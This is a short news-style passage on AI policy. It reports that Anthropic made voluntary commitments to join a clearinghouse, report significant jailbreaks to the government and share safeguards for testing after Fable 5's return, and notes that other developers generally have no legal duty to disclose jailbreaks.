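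Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse. When it announced Fable 5's return at the end of June, it also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials could test them. These are voluntary commitments by one company. Another developer that received a report of the same jailbreak could patch it quietly, and would usually have no legal duty to tell anyone unless someone had already used it to cause harm.
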